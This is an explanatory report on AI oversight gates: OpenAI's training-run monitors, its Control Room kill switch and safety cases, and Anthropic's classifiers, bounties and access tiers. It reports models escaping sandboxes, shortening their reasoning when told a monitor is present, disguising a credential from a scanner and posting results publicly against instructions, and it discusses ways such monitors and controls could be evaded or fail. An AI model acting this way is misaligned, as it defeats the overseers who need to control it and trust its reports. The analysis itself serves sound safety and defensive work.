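In September, a model in an OpenAI training run reached the internet through a misconfiguration in DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, and OpenAI's monitors quickly flagged it. This is better evidence than the replay because it happened in a real run.

The table compares the two cases with OpenAI's targets. The 60-minute figure assumes checks every 30 minutes, followed by the longest delay OpenAI aims to allow before an alert.

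| Step | Target | Replay of July | September incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape to alert | 60 minutes at most | About 30 minutes | Within 15 minutes |
| Alert to start of human review | None stated | Not tested | 3 minutes |
| Alert to stopping the run | 30 minutes to decide, unless staff show the alert is false | Not tested | About two and a half hours |

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the responder began the review while the run was still under way. Staff could have stopped the run early but did not. If the alert had the highest priority, as an escape to the internet presumably should, they missed the deadline in the August rule by about two hours. They were unsure whether to stop the run, a question the rule was meant to settle.

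OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days while it strengthened containment, and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune. This pause was separate from the August pauses and much broader than the rule requires, since the rule covers only the activity that caused the alert. A wider pause made sense because other runs could have had similar sandbox weaknesses. But it could not make up for the slow response to the first run, which had already been connected to the internet for more than two hours.

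### Reasoning that monitors can read

Much of this system depends on models writing down their reasoning. A tool call that opens a file may be innocent or part of a theft, and the chain of thought often helps the reviewer tell which. But GPT-6 Astra's system card reports a "substantial decrease" from previous models in how well monitors can use the model's reasoning, as Gizmodo notes. The UK's AI Security Institute also found the model more opaque than its predecessors, according to The Stack.

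According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI says Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models and that this was unintentional. Some researchers worry that future models could do more of their reasoning internally, where a monitor that reads text can't follow it. OpenAI says this is not happening with Astra.

The system card also reports that, in one evaluation, telling Astra that a monitor was present could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. This is more worrying than general brevity because, if a model writes less when it expects a monitor, its transcripts under monitoring are a poor guide to how it reasons at other times.

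Training can make this worse. If the scoring system penalises incriminating thoughts, a model may learn to leave them out while continuing to misbehave. OpenAI therefore has a policy against directly grading the chain of thought during RL, but it later discovered that it had accidentally done so in some runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. The same danger arises if a developer uses monitoring flags as a training penalty. There would be fewer flags, but the developer would not know whether the model had become safer or better at avoiding them.

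Activation probes offer a partial alternative because they do not need written reasoning. Frontier RL runs do not use them, however, so their monitoring depends more heavily on what the model writes and does. Adding probes back would not necessarily fix this, since RL might also teach a model to evade them. *AI safety at the frontier* notes that similar systems at Anthropic and Google DeepMind address misuse by people, not this kind of evasion.

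The monitors can still check an agent's actions when its reasoning isn't readable. An agent can't reach the internet without sending something over a network, and tool records or logs may capture that even if the agent writes little. Sandbagging and deception are harder to detect from actions, because a deliberately wrong answer can look exactly like an honest mistake. Losing readable reasoning is therefore likely to hurt detection of those behaviours more than detection of escapes.

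thezvi draws a similar line in discussing GPT-6.2 Astra. He expects monitoring of the chain of thought to have little value soon where it matters most, but accepts that monitors can, for now, catch particular escape or sabotage attempts when they see both reasoning and actions.

OpenAI's Astra system card treats the model's own alignment as the main protection for large-scale external use and monitoring as an additional layer, in a passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. In an essay published shortly before Astra's release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer", according to The Stack.

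### Missed abilities and false alarms

Even perfect monitoring of behaviour would not replace the checkpoint tests, because the monitors might first detect a new hacking ability during an attack. A lack of flags is also weak evidence of good behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect. It also notes that blocking a model's actions limits what it can learn about how the model would behave without safeguards. Blocking dangerous actions is still the right choice in a live run, but a clean record then partly reflects the restrictions on the model.

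False alarms are harder for outsiders to assess. OpenAI's August post estimates how much compute the monitoring uses but gives no false-alarm rate, and the company may not have published one. The rate matters a great deal under a rule that requires staff to disprove each serious alert. Suppose the system checks a million transcripts, ten of which contain a real violation, and catches all ten. If it also raises a false alarm on one in 10,000 harmless transcripts, staff will receive about 100 false alerts, and only one alert in 11 will be real. At 30 minutes each, the false alerts would take up to 50 hours of each team's time. With one false alarm per million transcripts, ten alerts out of 11 would be real, and pausing by default would waste little time.

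## OpenAI's Control Room and permission to run a job

When staff decide to pause a job, Control Room, which OpenAI announced on 9 November 2026, cuts the job off from the company's models. In the September incident, people had to shut the run down by hand. Under Control Room, any research job in which a model acts as an agent now also needs an approved safety case before it can start.

### How a job gets permission

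ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) gives the full sequence, from a job's registration to the engine's refusal. In pseudocode, it looks roughly like this:

```
RESEARCHER'S JOB
    job_id = control_room.register(safety_case)
    repeat until the work is done:
        output = engine.generate(prompt, job_id)

INFERENCE ENGINE
    generate(prompt, job_id):
        if allowed(job_id): run the model and return its output
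        otherwise: refuse
    allowed(job_id):
        if a saved answer for job_id is still fresh: return it
        answer = control_room.authorised(job_id)
        if there is no reply: return NO
        save the answer and return it

CONTROL ROOM
    register(safety_case): issue a job_id if the case is approved
    stop(job_id): mark job_id as stopped
    authorised(job_id): return NO if job_id is stopped or unknown,
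                        otherwise YES
```

The handling of saved answers and unknown identifiers is an assumption. The rest follows OpenAI's description.

A job can use several models, each running on many engines. All the job's requests carry the same identifier, so one instruction to Control Room can cut off every agent in the job without stopping other jobs that use the same models.

It is less clear what happens to a response already in progress. A check before each request wouldn't stop it, and a 20,000-token response takes nearly seven minutes at 50 tokens a second. OpenAI says no further progress is possible 35 seconds after Control Room receives an instruction, so the engines presumably recheck permission during long responses or cut them off.

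### Why the engine makes the check

OpenAI put the check in the inference engine instead of having researchers add a stop command to their own code. Raj explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026) that research code is decentralised and changes often, whereas the inference layer has a small number of uniform code paths. A team that writes new experiments every week can forget a stop command or break it. OpenAI has to get the engine's check right in only a few places, and it applies to new experiments automatically.

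The location of the stop command also matters if the model misbehaves. An agent with tools may be able to reach the job's code and alter a stop command there, by accident or on purpose. The agent doesn't need access to the engine's code, so it can be denied that access. This protection works only if the engines and Control Room run on systems that an agent can't break into, which is a demanding requirement given that agents gained administrator access to a research cluster in July.

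OpenAI's systems for serving customers are separate from its research systems. According to Raj, they are also more centralised, and the company already had ways to take a deployed model down.

### Cached permissions and the 35 seconds

Control Room would have to handle an enormous number of queries if every engine consulted it before every response. The engines therefore cache permissions, saving a recent answer and reusing it for a short time. Suppose an engine gets a "yes" at noon and keeps it for 35 seconds. If someone stops the job one second later, the engine will continue to serve it for another 34 seconds, until the saved answer expires and the next query returns a "no".

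In this simplified version, a stop that arrives at a random moment takes effect on any one engine after 17.5 seconds on average. If the job uses 100 engines, each with its own cache, they will stop one by one, the last probably close to the 35-second limit.

Caching greatly reduces traffic to Control Room. If a job has 1,000 agents spread over 100 engines, and each agent makes a request every ten seconds, the job would send Control Room 100 queries a second without a cache and about three with a 35-second cache.

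OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero. Control Room could, for example, notify the engines as soon as someone stops a job, but notifications can get lost, so saved permissions would still have to expire as a backup. A cache also helps research continue through a brief fault. If Control Room were unreachable for ten seconds, many engines could keep working on saved permissions, whereas engines without a cache would refuse every request.

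### When Control Room fails

Control Room is fail-closed, so the engines deny all requests if the service becomes unavailable. Requests stay blocked until the service recovers, whether a technical fault or an attack caused the outage, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. When OpenAI announced the system, this rule applied to frontier research, and the company planned to extend it to the rest within days.

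If the system were fail-open, meaning that work continues when the check is down, an agent trying to avoid being stopped would have a reason to attack Control Room. With the fail-closed design, an agent that disabled the service would lose its own access to the model once the saved permissions expired.

A single fault in Control Room can halt all the research that depends on it, including harmless work. If that happened often, researchers would press for exceptions, and each exception would let a model run without the check. Control Room therefore has to be very reliable to remain strict. OpenAI says it built the service to keep working when other systems fail.

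Failing closed helps only when Control Room gives no answer. It would not help if an intruder changed the records so that a stopped job got a "yes", or if a stopped job could use a running job's identifier. Preventing this requires tight control over who can edit the records, and identifiers that work only for the job that requested them. Someone could also run a model on an engine that never checks with Control Room. The Insider reports that OpenAI continually looks for models running outside the system.

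### The safety case as a condition of entry

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that long before AI developers used safety cases, safety-critical industries used them to show that a system was safe enough to deploy. OpenAI is applying the idea before deployment, while a model is being trained and tested, so a case has to show that a job is safe enough to run with the tools and sandbox it will use.

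Those details matter because a case for an agent in a sealed sandbox does not justify giving the same agent access to an internal server. When a job registers, Control Room links it to an approved case. The published sequence has no step to check that the job matches what the case describes, so researchers and reviewers probably have to check this themselves.

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September are the best public indication of what a case contains. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they apply only to RL training. Control Room, however, requires a case for any research job with agents, including evaluations. It is less clear what a case for an evaluation must show, and this gap is significant because the July break-in began in an evaluation.

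#### What evidence a case needs

The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring.

For alignment training, OpenAI wants developers to review the training data automatically and by hand. They should fix RL tasks that a model can win by cheating, and adjust the scoring so that cheating isn't rewarded. They should also track how often the model recognises a test and changes its behaviour, and set thresholds that block the run. These thresholds are the part of the guidelines most like a numerical gate, although they apply to test awareness rather than dangerous ability. A limit of 10%, for example, would have blocked the earlier OpenAI run in which measured awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

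To contain models, developers should protect sandboxes and the surrounding infrastructure with several layers of security. After analysing the safety of the exercise, they should have checkpoints from frontier runs attack those defences. The attacks should cover every service the model could reach during training, such as an internet cache, because the July escape began in a service of this kind. By 18 November, OpenAI said it was continuously running such exercises, with teams of its strongest models trying to reach the internet or contact agents in other sandboxes.

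Developers should also store the agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them. Otherwise an agent with enough access could erase the evidence of what it had done.

The monitoring must catch a high share of the known kinds of misbehaviour, and serious alerts need a response deadline. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language summary of the guidelines, the affected run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an alert in time.

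That rule would protect against an on-call engineer being asleep, but it might not have stopped the September run, because staff responded to that alert quickly and the delay came afterwards. OpenAI's 30-minute rule from August covers this situation, but people have to carry out the pause. A stronger rule would combine the two by having Control Room stop the job after 30 minutes unless someone had recorded evidence that the alert was false.

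#### Who approves it

Once the training team has written its case, another staff member looks for flaws in the argument, assesses the risk separately, and writes a dissenting report. The training team has to respond to it. The case then goes to several senior leaders, including the head of research or a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each can veto the run.

On paper, this is stricter than the Preparedness Framework, under which the company's leadership can reject its safety group's advice. A head of safety with a veto doesn't have to persuade anyone else. If three reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, at least one would spot it 87.5% of the time. The real figure would be lower because reviewers who read the same document tend to miss the same things. The dissenting report should help because it gives reviewers an account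 that the training team didn't write.

All of these people work for OpenAI and may want the run to go ahead. The guidelines make the senior leaders in charge of a run answerable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. That gives them a reason to be careful, but also a reason to interpret "incident" narrowly. As a further check, internal oversight bodies such as the board's Safety and Security Committee should be able to see the safety cases, and auditors should have enough access to verify them.

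Approval can be withdrawn if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate a case, such as a new security flaw. The developer should have a plan ready to pause at once every run that relies on that case. Control Room links jobs to cases, which could make this much easier because staff could look up the identifiers of all the jobs the case covers and stop them.

Pausing the runs may not undo the damage, because a misaligned model's output may already have been used to train another model. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, another Chinese-language report, says developers should be able to trace where such output went, including into training data and scores, so that they can remove its effects. OpenAI also wants developers to run experiments after a serious incident to find its cause, for instance by removing one element of the training at a time, and to publish the findings. A later safety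 case could then explain why the same failure is unlikely to recur.

#### Why full safety cases are an aspiration

OpenAI doubts that it can yet make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". An engineer who has tested a valve thousands of times can expect the next valve of the same design to behave similarly. But a model may gain new abilities and habits with more training, so evidence about its earlier checkpoints is only a partial guide.

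An "approved safety case" in Control Room may therefore fall short of what OpenAI would call a full one. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi isn't sure that the guidelines would be enough, but thinks that implementing them fully would put the industry "miles ahead" of current practice. That seems fair, since the dissenting report and the individual vetoes would be improvements even if the evidence remained imperfect. OpenAI said in September that it was still implementing the guidelines and expected them to change.

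### From a flag to a stop

This illustrative timeline combines the delays reported so far. The first two come from the September incident, the third is the longest the August rule allows, and the last is Control Room's stated maximum. Suppose 1,000 agents each produce 50 tokens a second, or 50,000 in total.

| Step | Time taken | Time since the escape | Tokens produced during the step |
|---|---|---|---|
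| Monitors flag the problem | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 45 million |
| A person begins the review | 3 minutes | 18 minutes | 9 million |
| Staff decide whether to stop | Up to 30 minutes | 48 minutes | 90 million |
| Control Room stops the output | Up to 35 seconds | 48 minutes 35 seconds | 1.75 million |

The agents could produce 144 million tokens before anyone decided to stop them, and another 1.75 million, about 1.2% of the total, while Control Room carried out the decision. If the 30 minutes start with the alert rather than the review, the first figure falls to 135 million, which makes little difference.

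Deciding to stop a job takes far longer than stopping it. Cutting the 35-second stopping time to zero would save 1.75 million tokens, while deciding one minute sooner would save three million. In September, about two and a half hours passed between the alert and the shutdown, which would be 450 million tokens at the same rate.

The number of tokens is only a rough measure of the potential harm. Real agents spend some of their time waiting for tools, so they would produce fewer tokens than this, and most of what they wrote would probably be harmless. But copying a password may take only a few dozen tokens, so a faster decision helps mainly against attacks with many steps.

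Letting a monitor make the decision would speed it up. OpenAI told members of Congress on 2 September that a person decides what to do after an automated alert, as Alex Goryachev recounts on his website. Control Room can also take instructions directly from a monitoring system, which may stop a job depending on the details and severity of the problem, according to The Indian Express. In the example, a monitor that stopped the job as soon as it flagged the problem would end the output after 15 minutes and 35 seconds, saving 33 minutes and 99 million tokens.

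The drawback is that every false alarm stops a job unnecessarily. This is probably acceptable for jobs whose agents could attack other systems, especially if staff can resume a paused job without losing much, but it may not be for a harmless data-processing job. It is unclear how often OpenAI lets monitors act alone, and how decisions are split between monitors and people will largely determine how fast the system is.

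### What the system leaves running

A stop cuts off the model's output, but the research program keeps running. It can still read files, process data it already has and send new requests, which the engine refuses. A script that an agent launched before the stop may also keep running, because it no longer needs the model. Staff therefore have to shut down the job's environment as well, and until they do, the sandbox is the main protection. OpenAI now runs frontier training in sandboxes inside virtual machines, which separate the job from the underlying computer, and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. A leftover script can do much less harm there than it could have in July.

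Control Room does not measure capability. In the published descriptions, stop instructions come from people and from monitors that look for misbehaviour, so a high score on a hacking test would not stop a job by itself. OpenAI could make test results stop jobs automatically by having Control Room withhold identifiers from any job using a checkpoint whose result was "block" or "human review", except for the follow-up tests. No published account of Control Room describes such a link.

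#### Pre-training

Control Room does not appear to cover pre-training. OpenAI says that the system connects every research inference workload, and its examples include generating output for training and evaluation, and processing data. Pre-training mostly involves comparing the model's predictions with existing text and adjusting the weights. This doesn't require output from an inference engine, so there is no request for Control Room to refuse. If staff used a model to write some of the training text, or tested a checkpoint partway through, Control Room would cover those jobs, but refusing them would not stop the main run.

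RL is different because the model learns from its own attempts. If the engines stop producing new attempts, the run can learn only from those it has already collected. Control Room is therefore well suited to stopping RL, which is also the stage that the safety-case guidelines cover. To halt pre-training, staff would need another method, such as ending the job on the cluster or using limits built into the chips.

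Control Room may also be unable to stop other computation. A stop would not apply to copies of a model on software that doesn't contact Control Room, or to other companies' models. When OpenAI's model contacted an outside chatbot in September, Control Room could have cut off the OpenAI model but not the chatbot.

#### Overrides and outside tests

OpenAI says that a person or a monitoring system can stop or pause a job. A pause implies that someone can later resume the job, but the published accounts don't name anyone with the authority to do that or to reverse a stop. The vetoes in the September guidelines apply to the review of a run's safety case, and they don't settle whether one leader could restart a job that another had stopped. The chief executive and the board may have the final say on restarts, as they do on decisions under the Preparedness Framework.

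If a researcher could register a stopped job again under the same safety case and get a new identifier, they could also restart it without a formal override. A careful design would suspend the safety case along with the job, or require a second person to approve the new registration.

There is no public evidence that anyone outside OpenAI has tested Control Room. According to CIOL, the company has not disclosed independent results on its performance, how often it has stopped a job, or how many of those stops followed false alarms. METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's monitoring as it stood in July, before Control Room existed.

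An outside tester could check these controls with a few drills. They could stop a large job at the busiest time of day and record when the last token appeared, switch off Control Room without warning to see whether any engine kept working, and try to register a job with an expired safety case. They could also send staff a realistic alert and time the decision, which accounts for most of the delay.

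## Classifiers and access limits on models in use

Control Room can require an approved safety case because OpenAI's staff plan their research jobs in advance. Customers send millions of requests that nobody at the company has reviewed, so the gates on a released model have to check each one almost instantly. Providers use classifiers, which evaluate the content of a request or response, and access limits, which depend on who is making the request.

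### How a threshold switches on safeguards

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 as its first model under the ASL-3 standard. The company's policy required this stricter standard if a model had reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not determined that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic had not settled whether Opus 4 needed the protections, but it applied them and said it might remove or adjust them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

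Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the standard, but the company expected that a later one might, so it began preparing the safeguards early. This gave its staff time to find faults in them before having to depend on them.

ASL-3 combined security for the model's weights with classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers were meant to block help with long, multi-step weapons work, not single facts that anyone can look up.

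Anthropic's 2026 system cards use two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns helping people with basic technical training produce known weapons, and CB-2 concerns novel ones. Claude Mythos Preview probably crossed CB-1, according to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on its system card. Anthropic used real-time classifiers, controlled who could be exempt from them, offered a bounty for finding flaws, and secured the model's weights.

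In November, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. In one test, expert teams used the model on difficult biology projects, and graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. No team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agrees with the decision but wants to know what score would have changed it.

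Once people have decided that a model needs a set of safeguards, the safeguards act on every request without waiting for anyone.

### Screening text as the model writes it

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the system that Anthropic used for ASL-3. The constitution is a list of rules, in ordinary language, for what to allow and what to block. The paper's example for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry but blocks requests about acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes sample requests and answers for each rule. Software then varies these samples, such as by translating or paraphrasing them, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on the results. Staff can change what the gate blocks by rewriting the rules and retraining the classifiers.

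One classifier checks the user's prompt. Another estimates at every token how likely the complete response is to be harmful, and the system stops the response when the estimate passes a limit. The second classifier has to run during the response because users see the text as the model produces it.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype classifier system and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a field. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical for everyday use, so Anthropic trained improved classifiers. In automated tests, the new system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals on real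 traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased inference compute by 23.7%. Because the human attacks were on the prototype, they are only indirect evidence about the new system.

One apparent success against the prototype was due to a fault in the stopping mechanism, which let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a response. A developer therefore has to test how quickly the system stops sending text as well as how accurately the classifier flags it.

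#### Cheap checks before costly ones

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) replaced the separate input and output checks with an exchange classifier, which judges the response together with the prompt that led to it. This catches harmful text that looks harmless when read alone, but it took 50% more compute to run.

They then reduced the computation required by using a cascade. In the final design, an activation probe checks every exchange as the model writes. For one mid-sized model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, examines the exchange. The system then combines the two scores, with a weight of 55% on the probe, and blocks the response if the combined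 score is too high. The combination works well because a probe and a separate classifier tend to make different mistakes.

In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The table compares the four designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

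| Design | Relative compute cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the saving in compute. Refusals fell much less than a comparison with the first paper's 0.38% suggests, and the final design has a slightly higher refusal rate than the two before it.

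The evidence on robustness is weaker. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. At the third design's rate, they would turn up one or none nearly half the time, so the test can't show that adding the probe made the system harder to break. No attack on the final design got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's. Nobody in the bounty programme fully broke the third design either, but experts outside the programme later did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

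### Why most blocked requests are harmless

If harmful requests are rare enough, most of the requests that even a very accurate classifier blocks will be harmless. Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, and the classifier blocks 95% of harmful requests and 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of 10 million requests, it would block 95 of the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, or about 105 harmless requests for each harmful one.

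In general,

harmless blocks per harmful block = f(1 − b) / (r × b)

where b is the share of requests that are harmful, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate. Better recall hardly helps. Even if the classifier caught every harmful request, it would still block 100 harmless ones for each. The provider has to lower f, or apply the classifier where b is higher. If 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, the same classifier would block about one harmless request for each harmful one.

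Adding a second classifier that examines only the requests the first one flags lowers f. Suppose the second classifier blocks 95% of the harmful requests it receives and clears 99% of the harmless ones. The table shows the results for 10 million requests when the first stage is the original classifier and when it is a more sensitive one that catches 99% of harmful requests but flags 5% of harmless ones.

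| Design | Requests sent to second stage | Harmful requests blocked, out of 100 | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless per harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier alone | None | 95 | 10,000 | 105 |
| Original classifier, then second stage | About 10,100 | 90 | 100 | 1.1 |
| Sensitive classifier, then second stage | About 500,000 | 94 | 5,000 | 53 |

Adding the second stage to the original classifier removes nearly all the false blocks but lets five more harmful requests through. The sensitive first stage catches most of those but adds 4,900 false blocks. Cunningham and colleagues' final system resembles the last row, since it escalated 5.5% of traffic and refused 0.05%. Accepting more false blocks is probably the right choice for weapons of mass destruction, where missing a harmful request is by far the worse error.

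These figures hold only if the two stages make mistakes independently. But a prompt written to get past one classifier may well get past the other, and both may flag a toxicologist's legitimate question.

### Safety margins and fallbacks

How much a false block matters also depends on what the user gets instead. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (using a model's outputs to train another model). A flagged request went to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and the user was told. According to Anthropic, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The system card describes a similar safeguard for work on developing frontier language models.

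A fallback makes it easier to block requests broadly, since a user whose harmless question is blocked still gets a good answer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway. The margin helps against jailbreaks because someone who gets slightly past the classifiers may reach only the harmless requests in it.

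Testers in an external bounty program found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic doesn't expect to prevent every jailbreak. It aims to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough to develop that it can detect them before they are widely used. It stores traffic from its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests.

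Anthropic has changed the margin several times since the launch. In June, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked their technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding work. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that rewriting the constitution had cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, mostly by allowing everyday health and educational questions. Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

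A classifier may block fewer requests because it has become more accurate or because its rules have become looser. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of a 60% fall in cyber false positives to a rule change that lets Fable find vulnerabilities but not develop exploits for them. The company says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as its predecessor's. To check this, an outsider would need to know the rate of missed harmful requests as well as the number of blocks.

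### Who is asking

The content of some requests doesn't show whether they are legitimate. A company may hire a security tester to break into its network, and the tester's questions will look just like a criminal's. Anthropic divides cyber work into prohibited uses, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. Prohibited uses, such as building ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual use includes penetration testing and exploit development, which can be legitimate or harmful depending on who does the work and with what authorisation. Fable 5 blocks this work for everyone because its classifiers can't verify a user's identity or authorisation.

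False blocks therefore fall heavily on a few professions. Even if only 0.05% of all traffic is refused, a security team could have most of its work blocked.

Developers can address this problem by loosening safeguards for verified users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strict safeguards, while organisations in security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has looser ones. Fable loses very little for most work. On a benchmark of scientific computing tasks listed in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, it scored 74.6% and Mythos scored 75.3%, and the gap comes from tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened.

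OpenAI also restricts the cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra, which it designated Critical in September, and offers the specialised GPT-6 Cyber only to vetted customers.

Anthropic can also limit access by product. Enterprise customers outside its cyber verification programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a tool that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether the customer has fixed them. These customers can use the model to find flaws without having general access to it.

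Once an organisation is verified, safety depends more on who uses its account and less on screening each request. Someone may steal the organisation's login, or an employee may misuse it, and the looser classifiers will stop less of what they try. Records of past use would help detect this, but some customers in the cyber programme may keep an existing arrangement under which Anthropic stores none of their data. Anthropic plans to run its monitoring inside customers' own systems instead, but until that is available, it will have no stored conversations to review for some of its least restricted users.

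A user gate also fails if it depends on an attribute the provider can't check. On 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government responded to the Amazon findings by ordering Anthropic to keep both models from foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it failed closed and suspended both models for all users. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after every legitimate user had been cut off for nearly three weeks.

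### A monitor that pauses and asks

A vetted user's agent can still do things nobody asked for. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox on more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. It used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, but it also suspected more often than earlier models that it was being tested.

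OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a gate that the company added to a long-running model its staff used internally. In one test, the model was told to post results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and then posted them to a public GitHub repository. In another case, it disguised a credential so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it. OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of an agent's actions, because each step can look acceptable even when the overall aim is not.

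If the monitor detects signs that the model is bypassing a limit, it can pause the session and let the user decide whether to resume. The user often has information the monitor lacks. For instance, a researcher may know that a colleague gave permission to use a server that the monitor classifies as off limits.

But users want the result, so they have a reason to continue. Suppose the monitor pauses 100 sessions and five of the pauses are justified. A user who always resumes will be right 95 times but will let all five real problems continue. OpenAI made the first version cautious and has been tuning it to interrupt less, which should help if most of the pauses it removes are false alarms.

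The user may also lack authority over the boundary. Users can reasonably waive restrictions they set themselves, such as where to post results. But a sandbox protects the whole company and sometimes outsiders, so someone responsible for security should approve before work resumes after an escape attempt. The damage may also be irreversible by the time anyone looks. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other participants in the public contest had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

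OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of earlier tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, though OpenAI gave no detection rate. It judged all the misses low in severity. One was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop. The harm was low only because the command timed out, so it would be safer to grade such cases by what the model attempted.

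OpenAI then restored limited internal access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. The published test doesn't measure how well users decide when to resume, and those decisions determine how much protection the pause provides.

### Stolen and open weights

Classifiers, identity checks and pauses operate in the provider's software around the model's weights, so none of them applies to a copy of the weights that someone runs elsewhere.

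This is why ASL-3 combined its classifiers with security. Anthropic has more than 100 security controls, including requiring two people to authorise access to the weights and limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The limit works because weights are very large. At one megabyte a second, a one-terabyte file would take more than 11 days to copy, which gives staff time to notice.

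Developers can't enforce these gates on open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own machine. The developer can't suspend an account, update a classifier on someone else's machine or recall the copies. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests still has some effect after release, but users can train it further to remove the refusals.

A gate on a closed model therefore keeps an ability out of general reach only until an open-weight model gains the same ability. How long that takes varies by task, and an open-weight model could already do the work in the Amazon report in June 2026. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 and reproduce the one exploit Fable 5 had demonstrated. Anthropic argues that the technique exposed none of the abilities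 unique to its Mythos-class models, so open-weight models will presumably take longer to match the most dangerous hacking abilities. Distillation could shorten that time, which is one reason Fable's classifiers screen for attempts to copy the model.

Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks takes this into account by scoring how much a jailbreak helps an attacker beyond what existing tools can do. One of its examples is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before then would have been serious, but the same result today would rate zero because every scanner detects it. Similarly, Fable's rules on finding vulnerabilities are meant to block only the discovery of vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find. As open-weight models improve, the same rules will block less.

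## Counting computation and enforcing limits in chips

Anyone who trains or runs a large AI model needs many specialised chips, even if they avoid every safeguard that providers put on their own models. Several laws therefore impose duties based on how much computation is used in training, and researchers have designed chips that would enforce a limit themselves. Such limits could also apply to pre-training, which OpenAI's Control Room does not appear to cover.

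### Counting the operations in a training run

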